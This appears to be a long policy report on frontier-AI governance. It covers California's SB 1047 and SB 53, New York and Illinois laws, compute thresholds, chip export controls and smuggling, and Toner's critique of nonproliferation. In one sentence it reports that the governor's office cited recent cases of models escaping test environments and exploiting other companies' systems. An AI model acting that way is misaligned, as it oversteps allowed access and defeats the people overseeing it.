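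Critics also pointed to what the public would lose if developers stopped publishing their models. In *Defense Priorities in the Open-Source AI Debate*, written for the think tank CSIS, Dahlgren (2024) argued that the US military benefited from open models because it could run them on its own computers and hire competing contractors to maintain them. He compared this with the Army's choice of a new assault aircraft, in which it rejected a bid that was $3.6 billion lower, partly because the bidder offered too little of the technical data needed for maintenance. High training costs were already pushing the AI industry towards a few suppliers, and limits on open models might speed that up. Dahlgren called his evidence preliminary and asked the Pentagon to measure how much it used open models, so he identified a plausible loss but did not establish how large it would be.

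### Supporters, opponents and the veto

Google, Meta and OpenAI opposed the bill, while Anthropic and Elon Musk gave it cautious support, according to Axios' *Newsom vetoes controversial California AI bill* (2024). Its sponsors were the advocacy groups Center for AI Safety Action Fund, Economic Security California Action and Encode Justice. Wiener called it a "commonsense measure" that put into law what large developers had already promised, according to ASIS International's *California's Legislature Passes Major AI Regulation to Implement Safety, Security Measures*. One likely reason some companies still opposed it is that they can revise a promise freely but could be sued for breaking a law.

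The computer scientist Fei-Fei Li argued that the bill would harm American innovation. Fortune (2024) noted that her own AI company had raised $230 million. Newsom expressed a similar concern shortly before the veto, predicting "a chilling effect on the industry" in remarks quoted by TheWrap.

Newsom (2024) gave different official reasons in *SB 1047 Veto Message*. He agreed that California could not wait for a catastrophe before acting, and accepted that the state might need to regulate alone. But he objected that cost and computing power were poor measures of danger. Smaller, specialised models might prove just as dangerous, so a law confined to the largest could give the public "a false sense of security". He also complained that the bill set strict standards for even the most basic uses of a large model, regardless of whether it was deployed in a high-risk setting or with sensitive data.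 He wanted rules based more firmly on evidence of what AI systems could do.

The first two complaints conflict, since addressing one would mean covering more models and addressing the other would mean covering fewer uses. Zvi Mowshowitz, a writer who supported the bill, did not believe Newsom really thought it was too narrow. The complaint about settings also fits this kind of danger badly, because a person planning a biological attack would use a general chatbot at home. It makes sense for software that screens job applicants or reads medical scans. The point about computing power was better, and later events have supported it.

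### What survived in three states

After the veto, Newsom convened a group of researchers, including Li, to propose a different approach. Their report, *The California Report on Frontier AI Policy* (2025), recommended that developers disclose more about their safety practices and that outsiders check their claims. Wiener drew on it for a new bill, SB 53, which Newsom signed in September 2025. Legislative staff called the bill "extremely light-touch".

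SB 53 requires large developers to publish and follow a safety framework that explains how they assess catastrophic risks and protect unreleased weights. Developers must report serious incidents to the state within 15 days, or within 24 hours if lives are in immediate danger. The law also protects employees who report dangers. It does not ban the release of risky models, require developers to be able to shut a model down, or require checks on customers of computing clusters. Brookings notes that the maximum penalty is $1 million per violation. Under SB 1047, a first violation could have cost $10 million for a model at the $100 million threshold.

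Legislators made further cuts to SB 53 while considering it. According to a California State Assembly analysis, they responded to opponents by removing independent audits, which would have begun in 2030, and by raising the revenue threshold for large developers from $100 million to $500 million. They also removed the attorney general's power to adjust the definition of a covered developer. The state's chamber of commerce and several technology associations had opposed the bill unless legislators amended it. Winshell (2025), in *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line*, attributed the weakening to industry lobbying.

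New York and Illinois followed with similar laws. New York's RAISE Act takes effect in January 2027 for developers with over $500 million in annual revenue, with fines of up to $1 million for a first violation, according to The Paypers' *New York RAISE Act* (November 2026). Illinois's SB 315, signed in July 2026, is the first state law to require yearly independent audits of large developers, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026) by the law firm Morrison Foerster.

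| | SB 1047 (vetoed) | California SB 53 | New York RAISE Act | Illinois SB 315 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Takes effect | never | January 2026 | January 2027 | start of 2027 |
| Published safety framework | yes | yes | yes | yes |
| Incident reports | within 72 hours | within 15 days | within 72 hours | yes |
| Independent audits | yearly from 2026 | none | none | yearly from 2028 |

*Regulating the Frontier* (2026), from AEI, a think tank that usually favours free markets, calls mandatory transparency "the right starting point" because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. In *Trust but Verify* (2026), Singer, Bateman and colleagues defend SB 53 on related grounds. They argue that acting too early may lock in rules that do not work, while waiting may leave people exposed, so a government should first make companies produce evidence. They still think California needs better outside testing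 and fuller incident reports, because a company can write itself a vague or lenient framework, and publishing it will not reveal whether the company follows it.

Newsom has since moved back towards the bill he vetoed. In September 2026 he signed SB 813, which sets up certification for organisations that check AI models, and a second law that creates a register of AI auditors. In November his administration recommended compulsory safety standards, independent testing throughout training and use, and letting the state order an emergency shutdown. *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026), his office's announcement, cited dozens of recent cases in which models had escaped test environments and exploited weaknesses in other companies' systems. The legislature has not yet adopted these recommendations. A shutdown order, like SB 1047's shutdown duty,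 would not reach copies that other people have downloaded.

### Did regulation harm innovation?

Newsom's *Executive Order N-9-26* (2026) declares that California's laws prove that growth and safety rules are compatible, and notes that 32 of the world's top 50 private AI companies are in the state. But he gave the same figure in his veto message two years earlier, before SB 53 existed, so it cannot show what effect that law had.

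How the regulated companies have fared is more informative. Anthropic, which is based in San Francisco, went public in November 2026 at a valuation of $1.3 trillion, according to *Policy can still work on short timelines* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026). An investment boom of that size is hard to reconcile with the claim that any safety law for frontier models would drive the industry away, though it could hide large compliance costs.

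SB 53 is much weaker evidence about SB 1047 itself, because it applies to only a handful of companies and omits the release ban and heavy penalties that critics feared most. The prediction that SB 1047 would discourage open-weight models also remains untested. American open-weight models already trail Chinese ones without the bill, so that gap must have other causes.

### How the compute threshold aged

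California kept SB 1047's threshold of 10²⁶ operations in SB 53, and federal officials used the same number in Biden's 2023 order and in a 2025 export rule. A compute threshold is practical because developers can calculate the figure before training starts, and small companies know at once that the law does not apply to them. But it works only while dangerous abilities coincide with large amounts of computing. Dahlgren warned in 2024 that the threshold might miss the abilities it was meant to regulate.

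By December 2026, SB 53's threshold of 10²⁶ operations did not cover many frontier models. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026), Anthropic's chief science officer, disclosed that most Claude models the company released that year had used fewer operations than that, including some that were the most capable of their time. He attributed most of the recent growth in ability to better algorithms. Kaplan's operation counts include the later stages of training, according to a clarification from Anthropic's Sam McCandlish cited in *backslashN's Shortform* (2026), a discussion on the forum LessWrong. SB 53 counts those stages too. Another participant pointed out that Anthropic's largest models could still have exceeded the threshold, since Kaplan said only "most".

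A rough calculation shows how quickly a fixed line can lose its meaning. Ho and colleagues, in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (December 2025), estimated that algorithms become about six times as efficient each year. If that rate holds, the computing needed after t years to match a 2024 model at the threshold is:

C(t) = 10²⁶ / 6ᵗ

After two years, a developer would need about 2.8 × 10²⁴ operations, or 3 per cent of the original amount. The rate is uncertain, but even a threefold yearly gain would cut the amount to 11 per cent of the original.

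The effect on SB 53 depends on the company. A developer with enough revenue must publish a safety framework if it trains even one model above the law's compute threshold, so Anthropic probably remains covered. But the law requires a safety report at release only for models above the threshold, so a model trained with less compute could advance the frontier without one. A company that never crosses the threshold has no duties under the law.

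Open-weight developers could easily be in that position. Engineers commonly estimate training operations as six times the number of parameters times the number of tokens (word fragments) in the training data. By this estimate, a developer could train a model the size of GLM-5.3, with 320 billion parameters, on about 52 trillion tokens before reaching 10²⁶ operations. If the model used only some of its parameters for each token, as many large models do, the developer could train it on even more.

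SB 1047 would have had the same problem, even though it required a state agency to update the operations threshold every year from 2027. The agency could not have lowered the separate $100 million minimum, which would only have risen with inflation. The bill's starting figures implied a price of $1 per 10¹⁸ operations. If that price halved, a model would need 2 × 10²⁶ operations to cost $100 million, so cheaper computing would have exempted larger models while better algorithms made smaller ones more capable. Newsom's warning about a false sense of security was therefore largely right, although he expected the trouble to come from specialised models rather than efficient general ones.

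The April version of SB 1047 offered a partial remedy by also covering any model that performed about as well as a 2024 model trained with 10²⁶ operations. That test would have covered the efficient Claude models, but it would also have applied to more developers every year, until university laboratories and small companies faced rules written for the largest firms. The $100 million minimum protected these smaller developers from those rules.

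Regulators could instead base the threshold on measurements of the model itself. OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that laboratories agree on limits based partly on pretraining loss, a measure of how well a model predicts text after the first stage of training. Kaplan welcomed the idea but pointed out that loss does not reflect reinforcement learning, the later stage in which models learn to write code and solve scientific problems. Tests of specific dangerous abilities, such as building a working cyberattack, are closer to what legislators worry about. But somebody has to test a model before anyone knows whether the law applies to it, and a small developer may have neither the staff nor a reason to do so.

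## The 2025 AI Diffusion Rule and limits on exporting chips

While California's laws regulate companies that train large models, the US government has mainly tried to control who can buy the chips that training requires. In January 2025, a week before leaving office, the Biden administration issued the AI Diffusion Rule, which extended its chip export controls from China and some other countries to nearly the whole world. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May, two days before companies had to comply with it. The administration has since let China buy more powerful chips, while members of Congress have tried to ban sales of the best ones.

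### Why chips are a chokepoint

Developers train frontier models on tens of thousands of graphics processing units (GPUs), chips that do many calculations at once. Very few companies can supply them. The American company Nvidia designs most of the advanced ones, and the Taiwanese company TSMC manufactures them. Only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that TSMC uses to print the finest circuits. If the governments of these countries agree to block sales to a customer, that customer has almost no other source of advanced chips.

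Chips are also easier to police than software. Sastry, Heim and colleagues point out in *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) that officials can detect large data centres, count the chips in them and stop deliveries.

The United States began restricting sales of advanced AI chips to China in October 2022 and tightened the limits a year later. Chinese companies could still buy chips through intermediaries in third countries or rent them in data centres there. The Diffusion Rule was meant to close both routes by limiting what those countries could buy.

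### What the rule allowed each country to buy

The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) issued the rule as *Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion* (2025). The law firm Kelley Drye explains in *Commerce Department Publishes Artificial Intelligence “Diffusion” Rulemaking* that the rule created a worldwide licensing requirement for advanced chips. Exceptions depended on the buyer's country.

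| Group | Countries | Access to advanced chips |
|---|---|---|
| Allies | United States and 18 others, including Japan, Germany, Taiwan and the UK | No cap for companies with headquarters there |
| Middle | All countries in neither other group, including India, Poland, Singapore and Israel | A national cap, with exceptions |
| Restricted | China, Russia, Iran and 20 other destinations | BIS would normally refuse a licence |

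BIS set the caps in units of total processing performance (TPP). A chip's TPP is the number of trillions of operations it can do per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. Nvidia's H100, then a standard chip for training, does about 989 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers:

TPP = 989 × 16 = 15,824

Each middle country could import chips with a combined total processing performance (TPP) of 790 million, according to *BIS Publishes Bold New Artificial Intelligence Diffusion Framework* by the law firm Perkins Coie. This cap, equal to about 50,000 H100s, covered imports through the end of 2027 and was the same for India as for Malta. A government could double its cap by signing an agreement to align its export controls, clean energy and technology security with those of the United States, according to the White House's *Ensuring U.S. Security and Economic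 Strength in the Age of Artificial Intelligence* (2025).

A buyer could import up to 26.9 million TPP a year, or 1,700 H100s, without a licence and without using up any of the national cap. This was enough for most universities, hospitals and ordinary businesses.

Companies that built large data centres could apply to become "validated end users" by meeting standards for physical security, cybersecurity and staff vetting. A validated cloud company from an allied country could build in middle countries without a separate licence for each shipment. It had to keep at least 75 per cent of its AI computing power in allied countries, and could put no more than 7 per cent in any one country outside that group. A validated company from a middle country received its own allowance, which would have grown to about 320,000 H100s by the end of 2027.

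Under the rule, a Polish cloud company could have bought 1,700 H100s in a year without a licence from BIS. An order for 10,000 would have needed a licence and used 158 million TPP, a fifth of Poland's cap. BIS planned to approve such applications until the cap ran out and refuse them afterwards, so five such orders would have exhausted the country's allowance. The company could have avoided the cap by becoming a validated end user, if it could afford the security measures. Choosing a newer chip would not have helped, because Nvidia's B200 scores about 36,000 TPP and the licence-free allowance covered only about 750 of them.

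The caps mattered most for training. GPUs in a large training run typically reach about 40 per cent of their top speed. At that rate, 1,700 H100s would need 4.7 years to perform 10²⁶ operations, the threshold in California's law, while 50,000 would need 58 days. A middle country could have trained a model at that threshold within its cap, but only by using most of its chips for one project.

### The control on model weights

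The rule also included the first US export control on model weights. It applied to closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations, and companies needed a licence to send the weights to most countries outside the allied group.

BIS exempted open-weight models. It judged that the benefits of publishing weights outweighed the risks for the time being, much as NTIA had six months earlier. US export law also generally does not cover information that anyone can obtain. A developer that needed permission to send its weights to one bank in Brazil could therefore have published them without permission.

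BIS also meant to exempt closed models less powerful than the best open ones, since a licence requirement cannot restrict abilities that anyone can get by downloading an open model. The control would therefore have covered a closed model only while it was more powerful than the best open ones. It was useful against theft and careless storage but did not restrict the publication of models.

### The government's reasons and the objections

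The White House said the caps would let American technology serve foreign governments and businesses while guarding against diversion, the resale of chips to buyers who could not legally get them. The administration also wanted the largest data centres to be in countries that could protect model weights from spies. Governments and companies had a reason to accept American security standards, because the agreements and validated status offered access to more chips.

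Nvidia called the rule "misguided" and complained that it covered technology already found in gaming computers. Ken Glueck of the software and cloud company Oracle predicted that it would shrink the global chip market for American companies by 80 per cent and hand it to China. That figure is hard to believe, since Nvidia attributed nearly half of its revenue for the year to the United States. Microsoft would probably have qualified as a validated end user, but still asked the Trump administration to remove the caps on friendly countries because customers there could not be sure of future supply.

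Governments in the middle group objected to their status. The rule placed ten European Union members in the allied group and left out the other 17, including Poland, although goods move freely among all 27. The European Commission replied that the EU was an economic opportunity for the United States, not a security risk.

Supporters of the rule could answer the complaint about lost sales fairly easily, at least for the next few years, because Nvidia could not make enough chips to meet demand. A chip that it could not sell in Poland would go to another buyer. Brad Carson, president of the advocacy group Americans for Responsible Innovation, made the same point about later legislation in *Senate NDAA Includes US First AI Chip Sales Provision*, arguing that every advanced chip sold abroad is one that American developers cannot use. This reply would weaken if supply caught up with demand.

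The risk that buyers would turn to China also seemed low in 2025. Jeffrey Kessler, the head of BIS, told Congress in June that Huawei, China's main AI chipmaker, could make at most 200,000 AI chips that year, and Chinese companies wanted those themselves. But a US cap would have given countries planning data centres for the 2030s a good reason to help a second supplier grow.

Supporters said less about alienated allies. Anthropic, which backed the rule and benefits when its Chinese competitors have fewer chips, proposed making it easier for middle-tier countries to earn larger allowances. It also wanted to lower the number of chips a company could order without a licence. Smugglers could have exploited the limit of 1,700 H100s by setting up 30 front companies that each ordered that many. Together they would have obtained 51,000, slightly more than a whole country's cap.

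### What replaced the rule

On 13 May 2025 BIS announced that it would rescind the rule. BIS told its enforcement officials to ignore the rule and promised a replacement, according to the law firm Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Artificial Intelligence Diffusion as Biden Exits*. It argued that the rule would have stifled American innovation and damaged relations with dozens of countries by treating them as second-tier.

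The administration turned to promoting exports. In October 2025 the Commerce Department launched a programme to sell complete packages of American AI technology abroad (Baker Botts, *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*). The administration negotiated with individual countries over large chip orders. In November 2025 it approved up to 35,000 of Nvidia's Blackwell chips, the generation after the H100 and H200, for each of two companies, G42 in the United Arab Emirates and Humain in Saudi Arabia. Each approval exceeded the national cap under the old rule.

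Policy on China loosened too. Nvidia had designed a weaker chip, the H20, to comply with the earlier limits. The administration blocked its sale to China in April 2025 and reversed the decision in July. In December 2025 President Trump said Nvidia could also sell China the H200, which is almost seven times as powerful as the H20 by TPP, in return for a quarter of the revenue. *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Washington was still allowing H200 sales case by case a year later. *Trump Just Got Handed a Warning From Both Parties* (Nash, 2026) mentions documents showing that the administration approved very large sales to Chinese companies.

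The Commerce Department has also used its export powers directly against a developer. In June 2026, it told Anthropic that the company needed a licence to give foreigners access to two of its models (Khawam, 2026, *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*).

### What Congress has tried to do

In September 2025 the Republican senator Jim Banks and the Democrat Elizabeth Warren proposed tighter limits in the GAIN AI Act, whose text appears in the Congressional Record (2025). It would have required chipmakers to fill outstanding American orders before exporting advanced chips. The Senate attached the act to its annual defence bill, which passed by 77 votes to 20, according to Washington Technology's *AI export control bill passes Senate as NDAA amendment* (2025).

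In *The GAIN AI Act Will Undermine the Global Competitiveness*, the think tank CSIS objected that the act would also cover older chips that Nvidia had designed to comply with export limits and that posed no security threat. David Sacks, then the White House's AI adviser, urged senators to drop the act, the law firm Akin reported in *White House Pushes Back on GAIN AI Act* (2025). After lobbying led by Nvidia, Congress left it out of the final law.

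In 2026 the same debate began again with stronger measures. The House of Representatives released a defence bill on 8 December that contains three of them:

- The AI Overwatch Act would ban sales of Blackwell-class chips to China and other countries of concern for at least 18 months.
- The Chip Security Act would require businesses to track their chips in order to catch smuggling.
- The MATCH Act would press allies to restrict more sales of chipmaking equipment to China.

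Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, said that legislators had softened the MATCH Act (Shepardson and Freifeld, 2026, *US House set to consider defense bill with new China chip restrictions*). The bill would still end exports of several important tools that China can now buy. It would also make the Commerce Department require licences for remote access to AI chips, including by Chinese companies that rent computing power abroad.

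The Blackwell ban might change little at first. Banks, its sponsor, says in *Banks Secures AI OVERWATCH Act in Senate NDAA* (2026) that it puts Trump's existing restrictions into law. It would mainly stop the president from lifting them in a trade deal, as he did with those on the H20 and H200.

Nvidia and its competitor AMD lobbied against the provisions, according to *China Chip Export Controls Targeted by Nvidia and AMD* (Mills, 2026). China also objected, according to *Beijing denounces US chip curbs as threat to global supply chains* (Chow, 2026). Support for the provisions grew in early December after senators questioned Nvidia's chief executive, Jensen Huang, about the diversion of chips to China (*New export controls put on fast track after Jensen Huang hearing*, The Business Times, 2026).

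None of this was law on 9 December 2026. The House and Senate had failed to agree on a common defence bill, and the Senate Armed Services Committee (2026) published its own text on the same day as the House. The Emirati newspaper Al Bayan (2026) lists the main differences as surveillance powers, aviation safety, a space academy and foreign donations to universities. It does not list the chip measures, so they do not seem to be holding up the bill. Many Democrats also refuse to vote for the bill without limits on the war with Iran. Both chambers must pass an identical text before the president can sign it.

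### Smuggling and location checks

In *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025), written for the think tank CNAS, Grunewald and Fist estimated that smugglers brought between 10,000 and several hundred thousand advanced AI chips into China in 2024, with 140,000 as the middle estimate. That middle estimate is nearly three times the Diffusion Rule's cap for a middle country. If the true number were close to 10,000, smuggling would hardly matter to a country of China's size.

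Prosecutors have since brought large cases. They allege that Megaspeed, an Nvidia customer based in Singapore, helped divert chips to China. The company denies this. The Diffusion Rule was meant to close this kind of route. Singapore was in the middle group, so any company there would have needed a licence or validated status for a large order. The Commerce Department has also restricted seven Asian companies, according to Nash, while federal investigators look into the illegal rerouting of chips.

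Regulators could also check where chips are after delivery. In one proposed method, a trusted server sends a chip a random message, and the chip signs it with a secret key and sends it back. Because no signal travels faster than light, the round-trip time t limits how far away the chip can be:

distance ≤ (speed of light × t) / 2

A reply within 10 milliseconds means the chip is less than 1,500 kilometres from the server. A chip in Shanghai, about 3,800 kilometres from Singapore, would take at least 25 milliseconds to answer a Singapore server, so it could not pass as a chip in Singapore. A slow reply is weak evidence that a chip has moved, since ordinary network delays can also cause one. Smugglers could defeat the check by extracting the key and answering from another machine, and the check would not detect a Chinese customer using a properly located chip over the internet.

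Nvidia opposes compulsory controls built into chips, arguing that hackers could exploit them. Such controls might also put off buyers. In July 2025 Chinese regulators summoned the company over suspected tracking and shutdown features in its H20 chip. Nvidia denied that the chip had any.

### Whether chip controls slow the spread of AI

China's largest data centres remain far smaller than America's. In *What Huawei's Horinger data center reveals about China's compute gap* (November 2026), Epoch AI estimated that Huawei's site at Horinger in Inner Mongolia, one of the largest in China, has about 7 per cent of the computing capacity of Colossus 2, SpaceX's data centre in Tennessee. China has plenty of electricity, but Huawei makes far fewer chips than Nvidia, and its best chips use more energy for the same work.

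Export controls probably explain much of this gap. They stop Nvidia from selling its best chips to China and keep the most advanced chipmaking machines from Huawei's suppliers. In 2024 DeepSeek's founder, Liang Wenfeng, said his company had never been short of money and that its problem was the ban on advanced chips. Still, comparing two sites cannot show how large the gap would be without controls, and Chinese companies also use imported, smuggled and rented chips elsewhere.

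Huawei's chips have become good enough for some important work. DeepSeek says that its V4.1 Flash model runs on them for a substantial share of live traffic, according to TechNode's *DeepSeek opens production inference code for Huawei Ascend chips* (December 2026). Running a model for users is easier than training one, because a company can divide users' requests among many separate machines, whereas a large training run needs thousands of chips to exchange results constantly. DeepSeek's announcement is therefore little evidence of whether Huawei's chips could train a frontier model, but it does mean that a complete ban on Nvidia's chips would no longer stop China from offering AI services.

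Critics of the controls point to the success of Chinese models. Just Security's *Amid the Open-Source AI Debate, America Needs a New Theory* notes that Chinese models made up 41 per cent of downloads on Hugging Face over a year, and concludes that controls may gain time but can no longer decide who leads in AI. By Raschka's measure, the best Chinese open-weight model was only three months behind the leading closed models in December 2026. Unrestricted access to chips might have shortened the lag, but it is much smaller than the difference in data centres would suggest, probably partly because of distillation.

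Export controls are better at slowing a rival's largest training runs than at preventing anyone from gaining a particular capability. A run that took 90 days on all of Colossus 2 would take about three and a half years at Horinger, and by then the Americans would have trained a much better model. A developer that wanted only to match the original model could do so sooner. If algorithms become six times as efficient each year, as Ho and colleagues estimated, then after about 18 months matching it would take 7 per cent of the original computing, which Horinger could supply in 90 days.

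The same arithmetic applies to small buyers. In January 2025, a developer using the 1,700 H100s that the Diffusion Rule exempted would have needed 4.7 years to train such a model. After two years of progress at that rate, the same chips could train it in about seven weeks. To keep small buyers from gaining that ability, the government would have had to lower the exemption every year, until it was requiring licenses for the computers of ordinary universities and businesses.

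## The Superintelligence Strategy paper and the case against long-term nonproliferation

In March 2025, two months after the Biden administration issued the Diffusion Rule, Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang published *Superintelligence Strategy*. Hendrycks directs the Center for AI Safety, whose sister organisation had sponsored SB 1047. Schmidt is a former chief executive of Google, and Wang then ran Scale AI, which supplies training data. The paper proposed keeping the most dangerous AI from terrorists with controls modelled on those for nuclear, chemical and biological weapons. In April Helen Toner, a former OpenAI board member, agreed with the authors about the danger but replied that such a policy would become less effective and require more surveillance every year.

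### What the paper would control

The nonproliferation part of the paper concerns terrorists and other malicious groups. For rivalry between great powers, the paper proposes "mutual assured AI malfunction", in which each state deters the others from seeking sole dominance in AI by threatening to sabotage their projects.

| Measure | What it would control | Who would carry it out | Existing control it resembles |
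|---|---|---|---|
| Compute security | The location and ownership of advanced AI chips | Export officials, chipmakers and chip owners | Accounting for enriched uranium and plutonium |
| Information security | The weights of models that could help someone cause mass casualties | AI companies, with help from security agencies | Secrecy about weapon designs |
| AI safeguards | What users can get a model to do | AI companies, under government rules | Screening of orders for DNA that could be used to build a pathogen |

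Compute security would let officials know where each advanced chip is and who has it. A seller would need a licence that names the buyer, and the owner would have to report any resale or move. The chips could also carry firmware (built-in software) that confirms their location and shuts them down outside approved places. This approach is modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors account for uranium and plutonium because even someone who knows how to design a nuclear bomb can't make one without either material.

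Tracking chips does not stop a thief from copying a finished model. Information security would address this by requiring companies to limit which employees can access the weights, vet those employees, and keep the files in data centres that are hard to break into. US law similarly classifies nuclear weapon designs from the moment somebody writes them down. Applying this approach to AI would rule out publishing the weights of any model that could help make a weapon of mass destruction.

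AI safeguards cover the models that customers can still use over the internet. Developers would train these models to refuse dangerous requests. They would also filter questions and answers, and check the identity of people who want help with sensitive subjects. A virologist at a known laboratory might get answers that an anonymous user could not. Companies that make DNA to order already screen requests in a similar way, comparing each order with the genomes of dangerous pathogens.

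The measures depend on one another. Safeguards are easy to remove from a stolen copy, and guarding one company's weights achieves little if a terrorist group or a careless company can train an equally capable model. The plan therefore works only as long as training such a model takes so many chips that governments can't overlook them.

### Where Toner agrees and where she does not

Toner, in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse*, begins by setting out the reasoning behind proposals like this one:

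1. AI is getting better at skills such as programming and scientific research.
2. Sufficiently advanced AI could make it much easier to attack critical infrastructure or release a new biological weapon.
3. Enough people want to do such things that somebody will try.
4. Society cannot reliably stop these attacks today, and a single one could kill thousands or millions of people.

She thinks all of this is basically right, but she rejects the advocates' conclusion that only strict and lasting limits on access can prevent a catastrophe.

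Her objection rests on two opposing trends. The most capable model costs more to train each year, while the cost of matching any particular level of ability falls quickly once somebody has reached it. A policy can therefore target either the frontier or a fixed capability. A frontier target follows the most advanced systems, whatever they can do at the time. Only a few companies can build those, so a government can keep track of them. A fixed-capability target is a set level of ability, such as being able to help a novice hack the US power grid or make smallpox in a garage.

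A model that can guide someone through making smallpox stays just as dangerous after better models appear, so a government that wants to deny terrorists this help has to restrict every model at least that capable. As the cost of building such a model falls, more companies, then universities, then individuals can build one, so the government must watch more people each year and will miss more of them.

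Toner compares this with an imaginary world in which a nuclear weapon needs less uranium, and less enrichment, every year. At first, inspectors could watch a few mines and enrichment plants. Eventually they would have to watch anyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. The IAEA treats 25 kilograms of uranium-235, in highly enriched form, as roughly enough for one bomb. If that amount fell sixfold each year, it would be about 116 grams after three years.

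Toner writes that much of the open-source community concludes governments should do nothing, since restrictions would be draconian and ineffective. She disagrees because the danger would remain and would still need another remedy.

### How fast a fixed capability gets cheaper

Suppose that a dangerous capability first appears in a model that costs $100 million to train, and that better algorithms cut the computing needed to match it sixfold each year. The cost after t years, in millions of dollars, is:

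cost(t) = 100 / 6ᵗ

That gives about $17 million after one year, $2.8 million after two and $0.5 million after three.

The sixfold rate comes from Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*. They used the results of 38 benchmarks to place 179 models on a single scale of ability. To separate better algorithms from sheer computing power, they assumed that a model's ability, C, depends on the number of operations used to train it, F:

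C = k × ln F + b

Here k is how much ability extra computing buys, and b measures the quality of the algorithms. They estimated k from three generations of Meta's Llama models, since the models within each generation differed in computing but shared a training method. The average was 0.168. Among the leading models, b rose by 0.297 a year, so the yearly saving in computing was:

e^(0.297 / 0.168) ≈ 6

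The estimate is very uncertain, mostly because of k. The yearly saving is fourfold with Llama 2 alone and twentyfold with Llama 3.1 alone. The full range is from 1 (no saving) to 50. When Ho and colleagues tracked the models with the best algorithms instead of the most capable models, their central estimate rose to ninefold.

Older measurements are lower. *Measuring the Algorithmic Efficiency of Neural Networks* (Hernandez and Brown, 2020) found that the computing needed to match a well-known image classifier fell 44-fold between 2012 and 2019, or about 1.7-fold a year. For language models, *Increased Compute Efficiency and the Diffusion of AI Capabilities* (Pilz, Heim and Brown, 2023) cites OpenAI's GPT-3, which cost at least $4.6 million to train in 2020. Two years later, the company Mosaic reported the same performance for a tenth of the price. That is a fall of about 3.2-fold a year,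 which reflects cheaper chips as well as better algorithms.

| Basis for the rate | Yearly fall in cost | After 1 year | After 2 years | After 3 years |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image classifiers, 2012–2019 | 1.7-fold | $58 million | $34 million | $20 million |
| Price of matching GPT-3, 2020–2022 | 3.2-fold | $32 million | $10 million | $3.2 million |
| Ho and colleagues, central estimate | 6-fold | $17 million | $2.8 million | $0.5 million |
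| The same, with cheaper chips | 8.5-fold | $12 million | $1.4 million | $0.2 million |
| Ho and colleagues, Llama 3.1 only | 20-fold | $5 million | $0.25 million | $12,500 |

The row for cheaper chips assumes that the computing power a dollar buys doubles every two years, as Pilz and colleagues report for AI chips between 2006 and 2021. This equals growth by a factor of √2 each year. Hardware and algorithmic gains multiply, so the combined annual factor is 6 × √2, or about 8.5.

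These figures cover only the computing for a single successful training run. A developer also pays for staff, data and failed experiments, and needs people who know the newer methods. Leading companies now publish few of those methods, so outsiders may benefit from them only after a delay, which would slow the fall in their costs. Distillation, which uses a stronger model to teach a new one, would make costs fall faster. Ho and colleagues left distilled models out of their estimate, although a newcomer with access to a stronger model would probably use this method. They also assumed that efficiency improves at the same rate for small and large training runs, because they had too little data to test this.

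Toner's argument does not depend on the exact rate. If the cost falls sixfold a year, it drops from $100 million to $1 million in about two years and seven months. At the 3.2-fold rate, this takes four years, and at the rate measured for early image classifiers, the slowest of the three, it takes eight and a half. Starting from a model that costs ten times as much adds only 15 months at the sixfold rate.

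For officials who track chips, the number of chips matters more than the price. If renting an advanced chip costs $2 an hour, $100 million pays for about 23,000 chips running for 90 days. Few buyers own that many, and a cluster of that size is hard to hide. After three years of sixfold annual gains, about 107 of the same chips could do the same work. After four and a half years, eight could, and they would fit in a single server. Toner likewise calls chip export controls useless for stopping someone from stacking eight GPUs in a basement.

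In practice, terrorists would not have to train a model themselves. Z.ai paid to train GLM-5.3 and then published its weights, which gave the public hacking capabilities that closed models had shown six or seven months earlier. Falling training costs matter here mainly because more developers could then publish a dangerous model. If every capable developer kept its weights secure and private, a capability that costs $100 million to train might stay out of reach of small groups for two or three years instead of six months. A nonproliferation policy could realistically gain at most those extra two years, and it would need the cooperation of Chinese companies that now publish their best models.

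### The adaptation buffer

Toner proposes using the delay to prepare. Her "adaptation buffer" is the period after people learn what attackers will soon be able to do with AI and before attackers can do it. During that time, governments and companies would strengthen defences against the new capability, such as power companies' security or the monitoring of disease outbreaks. Many of these defences do not involve AI.

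The buffer starts when experts can clearly foresee a capability and ends when it becomes widely available:

buffer = date of wide availability − date of clear forecast

It can therefore be lengthened at either end. Developers and governments can delay wide availability with limited, targeted restrictions. Toner approves of companies keeping their newest models closed while openly available equivalents follow months or years later, and she does not mind if people call that nonproliferation. Researchers can also make the forecast earlier by testing models for specific dangers. She praises companies for measuring in trials how much a model helps people with steps towards a biological weapon.

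Suppose testers conclude in January that a certain hacking skill will appear in frontier models in April, and an open model with the same skill comes out in October. The buffer is nine months. Releasing the open model three months later would extend the buffer to twelve months, as would making the forecast three months earlier. The later release is more useful because it gives defenders more time to look for weaknesses with the frontier model. An earlier forecast adds time before April, when defenders have only a prediction, and it is hard to persuade a water company to spend money on the basis of one.

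Toner thought one buffer had already begun. In early 2025 OpenAI reported that its models were "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, and she thought this forecast was clear enough to justify starting work on defences. Her timing seems good, since Anthropic tightened its safeguards against biological misuse with Claude Opus 4 a month after she wrote.

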